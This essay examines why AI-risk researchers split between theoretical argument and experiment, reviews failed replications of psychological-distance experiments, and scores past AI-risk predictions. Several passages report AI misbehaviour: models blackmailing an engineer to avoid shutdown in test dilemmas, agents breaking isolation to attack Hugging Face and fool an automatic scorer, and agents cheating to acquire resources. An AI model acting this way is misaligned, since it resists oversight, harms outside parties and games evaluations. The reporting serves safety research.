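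Ngo asked about a future model that could hold its own in debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky thought a model could do that by paraphrasing, without being able to do science, unless it made good points that no professor had made before. Ngo said this standard was hard to check and very high, since most professors might not meet it either. Yudkowsky's position was consistent, but it ruled out very little that anyone was likely to observe soon. The empirical side has good reason to complain about that, even if the theory is true.

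### Why arguments need tests

Ngo's best example was Yudkowsky's record. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had stressed an AI's ability to improve itself. Over the next decade, AI advanced mainly because people trained larger networks on more hardware. Yudkowsky granted that he had failed to foresee this, but maintained that his argument was right about what a sufficiently intelligent AI would do and that something else had happened first.

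Ngo answered that getting from the argument to human extinction requires a further premise, that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant. If that premise is false, the argument can be correct about its own subject and still be wrong about the future. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state such premises aloud. This is a stronger reason not to rely on argument alone than a general suspicion of abstract thinking, because a person can check every step of an argument and have no way to check that none is missing. Hanson's advice to vet abstractions on familiar cases doesn't solve this, because an abstraction can work well on all of them and still not be what matters.

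The philosopher David Hume gave the empirical side its oldest argument in the eighteenth century. He held that people learn what causes what only from experience, and nobody has experience of a superintelligence. In the essay "Of Commerce" he also warned against connecting too long a chain of consequences. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has eight steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it. The chance that they all hold is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. (The same arithmetic weakens long arguments that AI will be safe, and a catastrophe that could happen in several ways does not depend on any single chain.)

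Anthropic took a more moderate position in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It described the range of possible systems, failures and remedies as "large and difficult to traverse from the armchair alone". It had found even the near future of AI hard to predict, and expected the safety of later systems to be even harder to predict. But it accepted that some frightening problems might appear only in very advanced systems, so it planned for several scenarios and intended to adjust as evidence came in. If prediction is this hard, the main advantage of experiments is feedback, because an experimenter can discover a mistake within weeks, while someone who reasons about a system decades away may never discover one.

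Steinhardt adds that findings often carry over further than philosophers expect. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misidentify it, and they have kept finding the same weakness in much larger and more capable networks. But Steinhardt also thinks people have to reason about which findings will last.

Hume's argument is a problem for experimenters too. What they learn about today's models applies to later ones only if the later ones are similar in the relevant respects, and no experiment on today's models can establish that. Asking for more experience can also be unsafe, because someone who refuses to believe anything about powerful AI without observing it has a reason to want it built.

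### How far results carried in 2026

Anthropic's researchers measured how far one kind of safety training carries over. In 2025 the company had shown that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out, working mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and a smaller model. Each test gives the model a strong goal and a chance to reach it unethically.

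The team first tried the obvious method and had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas like those in the tests. They were surprised that training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's responses also included reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and then to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But training on close copies of the tests did not improve the models' scores on separate, broader audits. The team notes that such training is risky because it removes the visible misbehaviour and leaves most of the underlying problem.

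A quite different dataset, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice, achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on it also had the best overall score on the broader audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered here too. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrites its answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Documents about that statement and stories about admirable AIs also helped, and the gains survived some further reinforcement learning.

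These results support Karnofsky's warning that a good test score may not mean what it seems to, even though no model tried to deceive anyone. Argument alone could not have shown which training would carry over, so the researchers had to run the experiments to find out. But they showed it carrying over to new situations only in models of about the same ability. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and that current models are not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* has a related gap, because the team did not test whether improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

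The same limit appears when people judge the overall risk from a company's models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophe from misaligned models is unlikely, partly because earlier models showed no sign of hidden, severe misalignment. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

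Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that claim for the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but removed nothing from it.

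Ruthenis expected that limited capability would eventually stop being a reason for reassurance. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the abilities needed for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks, and hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. The experiments provide good evidence about the models that researchers tested, but extending the results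 to the next few generations still requires arguments about what will change.

### Other explanations of the split

Distance alone cannot explain why people disagree about the same distant system, so the split must have another cause as well. There are at least five other explanations, and each predicts something that distance does not.

The two sides may also differ in their standards of evidence. Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 conversations, suspected that Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what can be concluded from a given observation. Institutions apply such standards too. According to *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, reviewers liked a paper on alignment by Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, but the chair rejected it as "too speculative". To separate standards from distance, researchers could give both sides a theoretical argument about something close, such as whether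 an untried staff schedule will cause mistakes at their own workplace next month. If those who trust untested arguments about superintelligence trust this one just as much, and the sceptics doubt it just as much, standards explain the split better than distance does.

Values affect how much evidence a person needs before acting. Suppose a precaution means losing 1 unit of value but would certainly prevent a disaster. Someone who counts the disaster as a loss of 1,000 units should take the precaution if the disaster is more than 0.1% likely, while someone who counts it as a loss of 10 should wait until it is more than 10% likely. The second person will demand much better evidence, and may well call the first one's evidence speculation, even if they agree about every fact. If people state the same probability of catastrophe but still disagree about what to do, values are probably the main explanation.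 Values explain much less of a disagreement about the probability itself, and psychological distance becomes a more likely explanation if people's estimates change when researchers make the danger feel closer.

Incentives shape what researchers produce, whatever they think. Conferences reward measurable results, and companies need results that outsiders will understand. Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people". Theorists may have equally bad incentives. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner complains that many of the roughly 300 alignment researchers then working did theory with little connection to real models, while most of the rest did loosely related work or developed techniques that would predictably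 fail on superhuman systems. The best evidence that incentives explain the split would be researchers who run experiments for conferences but argue from principles on their blogs about the same future systems, since those systems are equally distant in both cases.

Training could also matter, and Yudkowsky prefers this explanation. He told Ngo that most people he argues with have never found a simple pattern that correctly covers new, unobvious cases, so they can't tell a deep generalisation from empty talk, such as blaming capitalism for everything. An experimenter could reply that theorists have too rarely watched an elegant idea fail in the laboratory. Both claims imply that people would carry their habits of reasoning over to other subjects, including near ones, and that students' reasoning would change as they learn a discipline. If philosophy and engineering students already differ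 on their first day, training is not the cause.

### Who writes papers with whom

The last rival explanation is that the two sides belong to separate communities, which read different work and rarely have to answer each other. Studies of co-authorship bear on this, but they concern the divide between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. They also traced links between researchers, counting each shared paper as one step. Within five steps, 16.9% of cross-camp pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the camp labels at random. The camps are further apart than chance would make them, though the gap is modest.

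Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connection between the camps depends on a few people is weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the network's overall structure. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within a camp only from 83.1% to 85.8%. Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Co-authorship alone can't show this, because people who work on different problems would seldom write papers together even if they got on well.

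There is also some doubt about who is in the safety camp. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers that appear in both collections. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. Most of the safety papers they disagreed about were on the reliability of ordinary machine learning or used a safety term in another sense. Roytburg and Miller deliberately chose a broad definition, so this is not exactly an error, but it means that much of their safety camp has no stake in the dispute over superintelligence.

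Nobody seems to have mapped which researchers argue from principles and which run experiments. Such a study would have to include preprints and blog posts, which Roytburg and Miller left out, and it should follow researchers over time. If researchers change their methods after they start working with the other side, while the systems they study remain just as far off, community is more likely than psychological distance to explain the split.

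The incidents of 2026 provide a rough check on whether distance explains the split, because they were recent, real and well documented. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the AI safety community largely saw these events as a crisis for alignment, and they present their own view as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity experts. If distance were the main cause of the split, people should have disagreed less about events this close. The disagreement fits better with explanations based on training or separate communities. The test is not clean, however, because part of the alarm concerned future agents that might learn to reason covertly, which are still some way off.

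## Experiments on distance and abstraction, and their replications

The case that psychological distance explains disputes about AI rests largely on experiments about locked doors, new apartments and history tests. Psychologists have repeated several of these experiments with far more people, and most of the effects were much smaller than in the originals or too small to detect.

### The founding experiments

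Two of the theory's best-known experiments used the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday activities, each with one description of how people do it and one of why they do it. For "locking a door", people choose between "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". Researchers count how many of the more abstract "why" descriptions a person chooses, so a higher score means more abstract thinking.

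In 1998 Liberman and Trope gave 19 of the activities to 32 people, some of whom imagined doing them tomorrow and others next year. Those who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions, with an effect size of d = 0.92. In 2006 Kentaro Fujita and colleagues asked 68 students in New York City to imagine moving into a new apartment, either just outside the city or just outside Los Angeles, more than 3,000 miles away. The students then chose descriptions for 13 activities they might do there. Those who imagined living near Los Angeles chose more abstract descriptions, with d = 0.55.

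Missing information could explain the wedding guest's abstract thinking, but it matters much less here, because people in both groups knew that someone who locks a door next year will still put a key in the lock. But the samples were too small to measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data well, ran from 0.18 to 1.66 for time and from 0.06 to 1.03 for space.

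### Confidence and probability

The theory can help explain how people reason about AI only if distance affects their predictions, as well as which of two descriptions of a locked door they choose. *Predicting the Near and Distant Future* (Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope, 2006) reported four studies of how distance affects prediction. In the first, people used a theory to predict the results of psychology experiments, and they were more confident when they expected the experiments to take place further in the future. In the other three, people predicted how well they would do on a test in a subject such as history. When the test was far off, they disregarded whether the questions would be multiple choice or open-ended, and relied on how much they thought they knew about the subject.

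This finding is probably the closest experimental support for Hanson's claim that distance makes people trust their theories too much, but it is narrower. Nussbaum and colleagues found the extra confidence when fairly abstract information implied the outcome, so people may not be more confident in every distant forecast. Greater confidence may also be justified, since a student may be right to ignore the format of next year's test if the teacher could still change it. To show that people are overconfident, researchers would also have to measure calibration.

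In *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates* (2009), Cheryl Wakslak and Trope tested whether thinking abstractly changes how likely events seem. They used several methods to put people into an abstract or a concrete frame of mind, then asked them to estimate probabilities. People in the abstract frame of mind gave lower estimates, even when the exercise used to put them in it was unrelated to the events they were judging. The theory predicts this because abstract thinking should make events feel more distant, and so less likely.

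Applied to AI, these results lead to opposite predictions. If a theory implies that advanced AI will be catastrophic, Nussbaum's studies suggest that distance should make people more confident that the catastrophe will happen. But if distance also makes people think abstractly, Wakslak and Trope's studies suggest that they should judge the catastrophe less probable. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

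A lower estimate of risk may also be more accurate. barfblog's *Estimating risk* quotes a 2015 paper by Eva Lermer, Bernhard Streicher and colleagues, who found that people give higher estimates of risk when they think concretely. People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, so Lermer and colleagues suggest that the right frame of mind could improve lay people's estimates of both. Professional risk managers might judge common events better if they thought concretely, but thinking abstractly did not make them more accurate about extremely unlikely events. Someone who thinks abstractly about an AI catastrophe therefore isn't necessarily underestimating its risk.

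### Reasons to doubt the published results

Soderberg, Callahan, Kochersberger and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction*, combined 310 effect sizes from 125 studies of the direct effect of distance on abstraction and 426 from 179 studies of downstream effects. They found medium-sized effects of both kinds. The average effect of temporal distance on abstraction was d = 0.49. They also found some evidence of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't.

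Publication bias can greatly exaggerate an effect when studies are small. In an experiment with 32 people in two equal groups, the difference has to reach about d = 0.72 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1, most experiments of that size would find nothing, and the few that reached significance by chance would show an effect at least seven times too large. Averaging the published results would not correct this, because they would all be overestimates.

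In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood (2021) list the earlier experiments with the Behavior Identification Form that they knew of from outside their own laboratory. Four published experiments, with 160 participants in total, had found a significant effect in the predicted direction. The largest experiment on the list, which Yoav Bar-Anan ran in 2009 and did not publish, had 897 participants and found a small effect in the opposite direction (−0.18).

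Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed Soderberg's data in a 2024 preprint, using newer statistical methods that correct for publication bias. Calderon and colleagues report that Maier's team estimated the direct effect to be near zero. The literature also contained far more positive results than studies with so few participants should have produced. Such corrections depend on assumptions about which results went unpublished, and Sánchez and colleagues warn that small differences in those assumptions can change the answer a great deal, so new experiments are better evidence.

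Few researchers had run replications. In 2020 Sofia Calderon, who later led the multilab study, and her colleagues retested the claim that people think more abstractly about unlikely events. Wakslak, Trope and colleagues had made this claim in *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely* (2006). They found, for example, that people sorted objects into broader categories when an event was improbable. Their experiment with the Behavior Identification Form had only 26 participants. Calderon's retest did not confirm the original finding.

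Results from retests of downstream effects were equally unclear. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judge wrongs more harshly, and good deeds more favourably, when the acts are psychologically distant. Gong and Medin repeated the experiments and found the opposite. Žeželj and Jokić tried to resolve the conflict with four larger studies, reported in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014). They found no systematic effect of temporal distance, but social distance had the effect that Eyal and colleagues had described. The lack of a systematic temporal effect makes this research harder to apply to AI risk, because writers on that subject invoke temporal distance more than any other kind.

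Of the careful tests, the one by Sánchez and colleagues themselves produced the best result for the theory. One of them, Alison Ledgerwood, had also worked on the 2015 meta-analysis. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their data analysis plan beforehand. Students at the University of California, Davis picked out the date one day or one year ahead, spent a minute imagining their lives at that time, and then filled in all 25 items of the form. The team excluded students who got the date wrong or failed other checks, which left 485.

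Students who imagined a year ahead chose 13.88 abstract descriptions on average, and those who imagined the next day chose 12.60. For instance, 79% of the year-ahead group described reading as "gaining knowledge" instead of "following lines of print", compared with 63% of the next-day group. The effect size was d = 0.28, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.46. The interval excludes zero, but the effect is only a little over half the meta-analytic average and less than a third of the 1998 result. Sánchez and colleagues concluded that the meta-analysis had probably overestimated the effect. A study would need 554 participants for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of this size, compared with the 174 implied by the meta-analysis.

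### The multilab study

In February 2022, while the multilab project was still recruiting laboratories, Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) argued that questionable research practices had produced the theory's significant results. It predicted that the project would show the true effect to be negligible, below d = 0.2.

Calderon and colleagues published the results in April 2026 as a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the plan before anyone collects data. They screened more than a hundred experiments to find ones worth repeating. They also checked five measures of abstraction by asking people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms. Only scores on the Behavior Identification Form changed as expected, with a very large effect (d = 1.42). They therefore repeated Liberman and Trope's experiment on time and Fujita's on space, working from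 the original materials.

No suitable experiment existed for social distance or likelihood, so the team adapted the same designs. For social distance, a 24-year-old British woman might imagine the activities being done by Hannah, who is 26 and shares several of her interests, or by Paul, who is 44 and shares none. For likelihood, people imagined helping a friend who would move house only if he got a new job, which he thought was either 95% or 5% likely.

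Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable data from 11,775 people, each of whom took part in one of the four experiments. Their average age was about 22, and 69% were women.

| Kind of distance | Near and distant versions | Original effect (d) | Multilab effect (d), with 95% interval | Difference in abstract answers | Effect on felt distance (d) |
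|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.32 more out of 19 | 0.98 |
| Space | Near home; a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.11 more out of 13 | 1.22 |
| Social relation | Similar person; dissimilar person | None | −0.27 (−0.35 to −0.19) | 1.39 fewer out of 25 | 1.58 |
| Likelihood | 95% chance; 5% chance | None | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 0.06 more out of 9 | 1.98 |

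Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction with an interval that excluded zero, and it was tiny. Out of 19 descriptions, people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09 abstract ones on average, and people who imagined next year chose 9.41. A random person imagining next year had a 52% chance of scoring above a random person imagining tomorrow, compared with the 74% implied by the original effect.

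An experiment would need 4,927 people to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. It would need 18,682 people for space and 31,787 for likelihood. The median sample in the earlier literature was 70, and none of the earlier experiments had enough people to reliably detect any of these three effects. If the new estimates are right, the original researchers could have found significant results only through luck or selective reporting, even if the theory is slightly true.

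Participants did notice the distances. After their own experiment, each participant read the scenario from one of the other three experiments and rated how close or distant it felt. These ratings gave the large effects in the table's last column. If weak scenarios explained the small effects on abstraction, laboratories where people felt the distance more strongly should have found larger effects on abstraction. Calderon and colleagues found no evidence of this.

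The reversed effect of social distance has a different explanation. People seem to describe those who resemble them in kinder terms, and the abstract descriptions sounded nicer than the concrete ones, so people chose more abstract descriptions for a Hannah than for a Paul. For instance, "showing friendliness" is a warmer way to describe greeting someone than "saying hello". A reviewer of the plan had raised the possibility that the abstract descriptions sounded nicer, and a separate group of raters agreed when they compared the two directly (d = 0.75).

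Calderon and colleagues estimated the effect of social distance for descriptions that sounded equally positive and found it was 0.006, practically zero. The same correction raised the effect of time from 0.08 to 0.12, so differences in how positive the descriptions sounded had obscured part of it. The corrected effect of time is still only about an eighth of the originally reported effect.

The small effect of time also varied across activities. Five of the 19 showed a clear effect in the predicted direction, and five showed a clear opposite effect. If distance shifted people's thinking in general, most activities should have shown an effect in the same direction.

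Results varied between laboratories no more than chance would produce. For time, the analysis implies that the true effect in another laboratory of the same kind would probably lie between −0.13 and 0.29. The Davis result of 0.28 falls just inside that range, so the two studies are compatible. Davis may have found a larger effect by chance, or its procedure may have worked better, since spending a minute picturing their lives a year ahead could bring participants' goals to mind.

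A separate group of researchers tested the theory more broadly in *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025). They repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies, each with 2.5 times as many people as the original, for 6,513 in all. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was below a correlation of r = 0.10, which is equivalent to about d = 0.2.

Some of the effects that failed to replicate may be real but small. The replications had about 326 participants on average, and a study of that size with two equal groups has slightly less than an even chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. But if all 20 effects had been that large, about nine of the replications should have succeeded, and only one did.

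### The replies to the multilab study

Two commentaries on the multilab study appeared in the same journal in 2026. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* attributes the failure to how the study was carried out. It argues that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the language they read, that some translations lost the intended meaning, and that the distances were confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive things sounded. It adds that the manipulation checks did not test the actual manipulations. Calderon and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original analyses answer part of this criticism.

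Many participants were inattentive: 17% across the four experiments, and 21.5% in the experiment on time, could not identify the distance they had just read about. When Calderon and colleagues excluded these people, the effect of time was still 0.08, but its interval now just included zero. The other results hardly changed.

The check would have missed people who remembered the words "next year" but never imagined it. Still, inattention would have to be extraordinarily common to explain the result, since about nine in ten participants would have had to ignore the instruction completely to shrink an effect of 0.92 to 0.08. If a fifth had ignored it, the effect would have been roughly 0.7.

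The complaint about language is harder to settle. The laboratories used 15 languages and had every translation independently translated back, and the effects did not vary detectably by country or language. Back-translation can confirm that a phrase means "securing the house", but not that it sounds just as abstract in Turkish or Polish. Comparing laboratories also cannot show how the non-native speakers within each one responded. But bad translations are unlikely to have hidden a large effect, because laboratories that needed no translation should have found it and stood out from the rest.

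The objection to the manipulation checks has some merit. Anyone can report that next year feels further away than tomorrow, so such a report doesn't prove that participants in the experiment on time had next year in mind when they chose between "watering plants" and "making the room look nice". Calderon and colleagues had people rate a scenario from another experiment so that their ratings would not depend on memory or on their earlier answers, but this meant that nobody rated the distance they had imagined.

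If the distances were too weak, that also counts against the original experiments, because Liberman and Trope likewise asked people to imagine tomorrow or next year. An instruction too weak to change how thousands of people think is unlikely to have had such a large effect on 32. The complaint is more convincing for the social experiment, which was new and mixed up distance with liking. Correcting for that removed the reversed effect, but the predicted effect still did not appear.

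The commentary also reports a reanalysis of some of the multilab data and a new replication study. Both show an effect of temporal distance, as the multilab study did, so the dispute is about the size of the effect. Even with an effect size of 0.28, as at Davis, a random person thinking about next year would have only a 58% chance of thinking more abstractly than a random person thinking about a nearer time. An effect that small could hardly explain why some AI researchers rely on general arguments while others reject them.

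In defence of the theory, the commentary adds that high-level features change less over distance. This gives people a good reason to think abstractly about distant things, but it doesn't prove that they do so when the information is the same. If the general features of advanced AI are the most likely to last, someone reasoning about a system thirty years away is right to concentrate on them.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories* also discusses the study's design and measurements, but is mainly about how psychologists should respond to such results. It recommends revising theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them successes or failures, and proposes making research on the theory easier to find and reuse.

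Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the Behavior Identification Form captures only part of what the theory means by abstraction. It measures whether people think about why or how an action is done, but not, for example, how broadly they sort things into categories. They cite a 2023 study by Nguyen and colleagues suggesting that a modified form may produce larger and more reliable effects of time. But they argue that researchers should be able to predict when the effects of such a broad and influential theory will appear. If its defenders now think it holds only for some measures or instructions, they can specify which ones before the next experiment.

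### Evidence from ordinary writing

Some of the better evidence for the theory comes from what people write outside experiments. Snefjella and Kuperman (2015), in *Concreteness and psychological distance in natural language use*, found that people use less concrete words in social-media posts when they mention cities or times that are further away, or people they are less close to. Bhatia and Walasek (2016), in *Event construal and temporal distance in natural language*, found the same for future dates on Twitter. They also found that the wording of *New York Times* articles about American presidential elections became more concrete as the election approached.

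These studies have large samples of natural behaviour and don't depend on questionnaires. But they cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of having less information. Reporters can describe rallies, polls and quarrels between named candidates a month before an election, but not three years before, when most of those things haven't happened. People also write about near and distant events for different purposes. Someone who mentions tomorrow's train, for example, is probably making practical arrangements.

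The text studies therefore show that people write more abstractly about distant things, but not whether distance itself is the cause. Solar eclipses would make a better test because astronomers can calculate the time and path of an eclipse fifty years away about as confidently as those of next year's, so a writer has almost the same facts about both. If articles about the later eclipse were still more abstract, missing information would be a poor explanation. Without such a test, abstract language in writing on AI is only weak evidence of bias.

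### What remains for explaining disputes about AI

The multilab study tested only the direct effect of distance on abstraction. It did not retest whether distance makes people more confident in theories, or whether abstract thinking lowers their estimates of probability. Nussbaum and colleagues varied distance and measured confidence, so distance could still affect confidence without abstraction playing any part. Wakslak and Trope varied abstraction directly, so their result could hold even if distance never made anyone think abstractly, and it might then apply to people who think abstractly for other reasons, such as training in philosophy.

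The claim that distance affects prediction by raising abstraction has weaker support. Suppose that distance raises abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, as in the experiment on time, and that each standard deviation of abstraction raises confidence by half a standard deviation. Distance would then raise confidence through abstraction by 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 standard deviations, which is too small to notice.

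Even if half of the variation in people's scores on the Behavior Identification Form were random, correcting for it would raise 0.08 only to about 0.11. If distance has a large effect on confidence, most of that effect must arise in some other way, or through a kind of abstraction that the form does not measure. Calderon and colleagues also find the large downstream effects in the literature puzzling, and encourage researchers to look for explanations that do not rely on construal level theory.

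One possible explanation is that people know less detail about distant events. Someone predicting the result of an experiment planned for next week may know that recruiting is going badly and the software keeps crashing, while someone predicting the result of one planned for next year has only the theory to go on. A forecaster of advanced AI is in a similar position to the second person. This lack of detail would produce the same overconfidence that Hanson worries about, but the remedy would be to ask what could go wrong, and making the future feel closer might not help.

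The confidence finding also needs confirmation before anyone relies on it. In the 2025 audit, only one of 20 randomly chosen studies replicated. That sample is small, so the replication rate for the whole literature could be as high as about a quarter. Even at that rate, without other information, each of Nussbaum's studies would be more likely to fail than to replicate. The four studies agree with one another, which is some evidence for the finding, but they all come from one research group and from a period when small samples and selective reporting were common in social psychology.

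The most relevant of the four would not be difficult to retest. Researchers could describe a theory and a planned experiment to about 800 people, varying only when the experiment will take place. A sample of that size would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. They could then run the experiment and compare its results with people's confidence to see whether the extra confidence was mistaken.

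## How AI risk arguments made since 2008 have fared

Enough has happened in AI since 2008 to compare early arguments with events, and to look for the distortions that Hanson blamed on psychological distance. Nobody seems to have done this systematically. A systematic study would take a representative sample of old claims, decide in advance what counts as success, and compare claims about the near future with those about the distant future. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) came closest, but it examined only five cases, and most of the relevant events came later.

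### Eight claims and how to score them

Armstrong and colleagues treat any statement about future AI that could turn out false as a prediction. If a statement is too philosophical to test, they look for the most reasonable testable claim behind it. For example, the philosopher John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof that AI is impossible. Armstrong and colleagues turn this into the weaker prediction that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference. They also warn against the debating trick of broadening an opponent's claim while narrowing one's own.

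Four of the claims in the table come from people who argued from general principles that AI would be dangerous. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made one in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008, and Bostrom restated it in *Superintelligence* in 2014. Yudkowsky made the other three in December 2008, in *Hard Takeoff* and in a summary of his views written during his debate with Hanson. Hanson made two of the four sceptical claims, in that debate and in his conversation with AI Impacts, and the machine-learning researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun made one each.

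| Claim | Author and date | Horizon | Confidence | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AIs will protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their goals | Omohundro, 2008; Bostrom, 2014 | No date | "Almost every" system (Omohundro); many agents, probably (Bostrom) | Some agents behave like this, but "almost every" is unproven |
| A self-improving AI will overtake everything else within weeks or hours | Yudkowsky, 2008 | No date | Likely | Has not happened, and may still |
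| Intelligence is mostly architecture, and architecture is mostly deep insight | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Up to the first general AI | Stated flatly | Mostly wrong |
| English sentences cannot describe good values, and tests cannot guarantee them | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Up to the first general AI | Stated flatly | Doubtful about sentences, right about tests |
| Progress will be gradual and shared, probably with copied human brains first | Hanson, 2008 | Probably within a century | Under 1% for a sudden takeover by one hand-coded AI | Right so far about sharing, wrong about brains |
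| This AI boom is like earlier ones, and problems will show before it is too late | Hanson, 2019 | A century or more | Probable | Wrong about the boom, right so far about warnings |
| Fearing killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | Ng, 2015 | Far future | High | Serious incidents within eleven years, but no killer robots |
| A model trained only on text will never learn simple facts about physical objects | LeCun, 2022 | Any future model | "Never" | Wrong within about a year |

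The selection favours claims that people still talk about, which tend to be predictions that were striking or that came true. Yudkowsky made three of the four alarmed claims and Hanson made two of the four sceptical ones, so the table compares a few individuals more than two schools of thought.

Hindsight also makes lucky guesses look like insight, and so many people commented on these posts that some guess was likely to look prophetic. Under *Hard Takeoff*, a commenter called luzr suggested that a working AI's code would be fairly small and its "mind" would be a vast number of coefficients produced by a learning process. That describes today's models far better than Yudkowsky's own expectations did.

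### Goals that most agents would share

In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro used the example of a robot whose only goal is harmless: playing chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to do that. It also has a reason to break into other machines and take resources, because more computers would let it play better. Omohundro thought that such a robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

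He also described how machines would come to be like this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles, spending money on petrol and ending up no better off. An AI that could rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies before anyone exploited them. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent without these inconsistencies behaves as if it were maximising a single measure of how good outcomes are. The AI would then protect that measure from change, because a version of itself with other goals would do less to achieve its present ones.

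In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued more cautiously that some intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This claim allows exceptions, and Omohundro had also acknowledged that designers could deliberately counteract the drives.

In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong and his co-authors separated the weak claim that an AI could develop the drives Omohundro described from the strong claim that it very likely would. They considered the weak claim nearly certain, but thought the strong one needed further assumptions. An AI might, for example, decide that becoming a strict maximiser was too dangerous, because it could permanently lose values it had failed to write down. Humans also seem to be counterexamples, since many turn down powerful careers and some give up mental sharpness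 for pleasure. A commenter objected that pleasure is one of the things people want sharpness for. The paper's reasoning would also imply that people who spend money on trips to Tahiti don't earn money in order to buy things they want.

In July 2026 the weak claim got its most dramatic support so far. OpenAI was testing its agents on hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. In OpenAI's early account, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats, the agents were trying to steal solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated on OpenAI's premises for six days and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*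 that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing them.

Much of this matches Omohundro's description. The agents had a narrow and apparently harmless goal, and they broke into other machines and took computing power because this would help them reach it. But they didn't consistently protect themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, and several crashed their own runs while collecting information for the rest. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were low on budget or believed they would fail anyway, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to volunteer.

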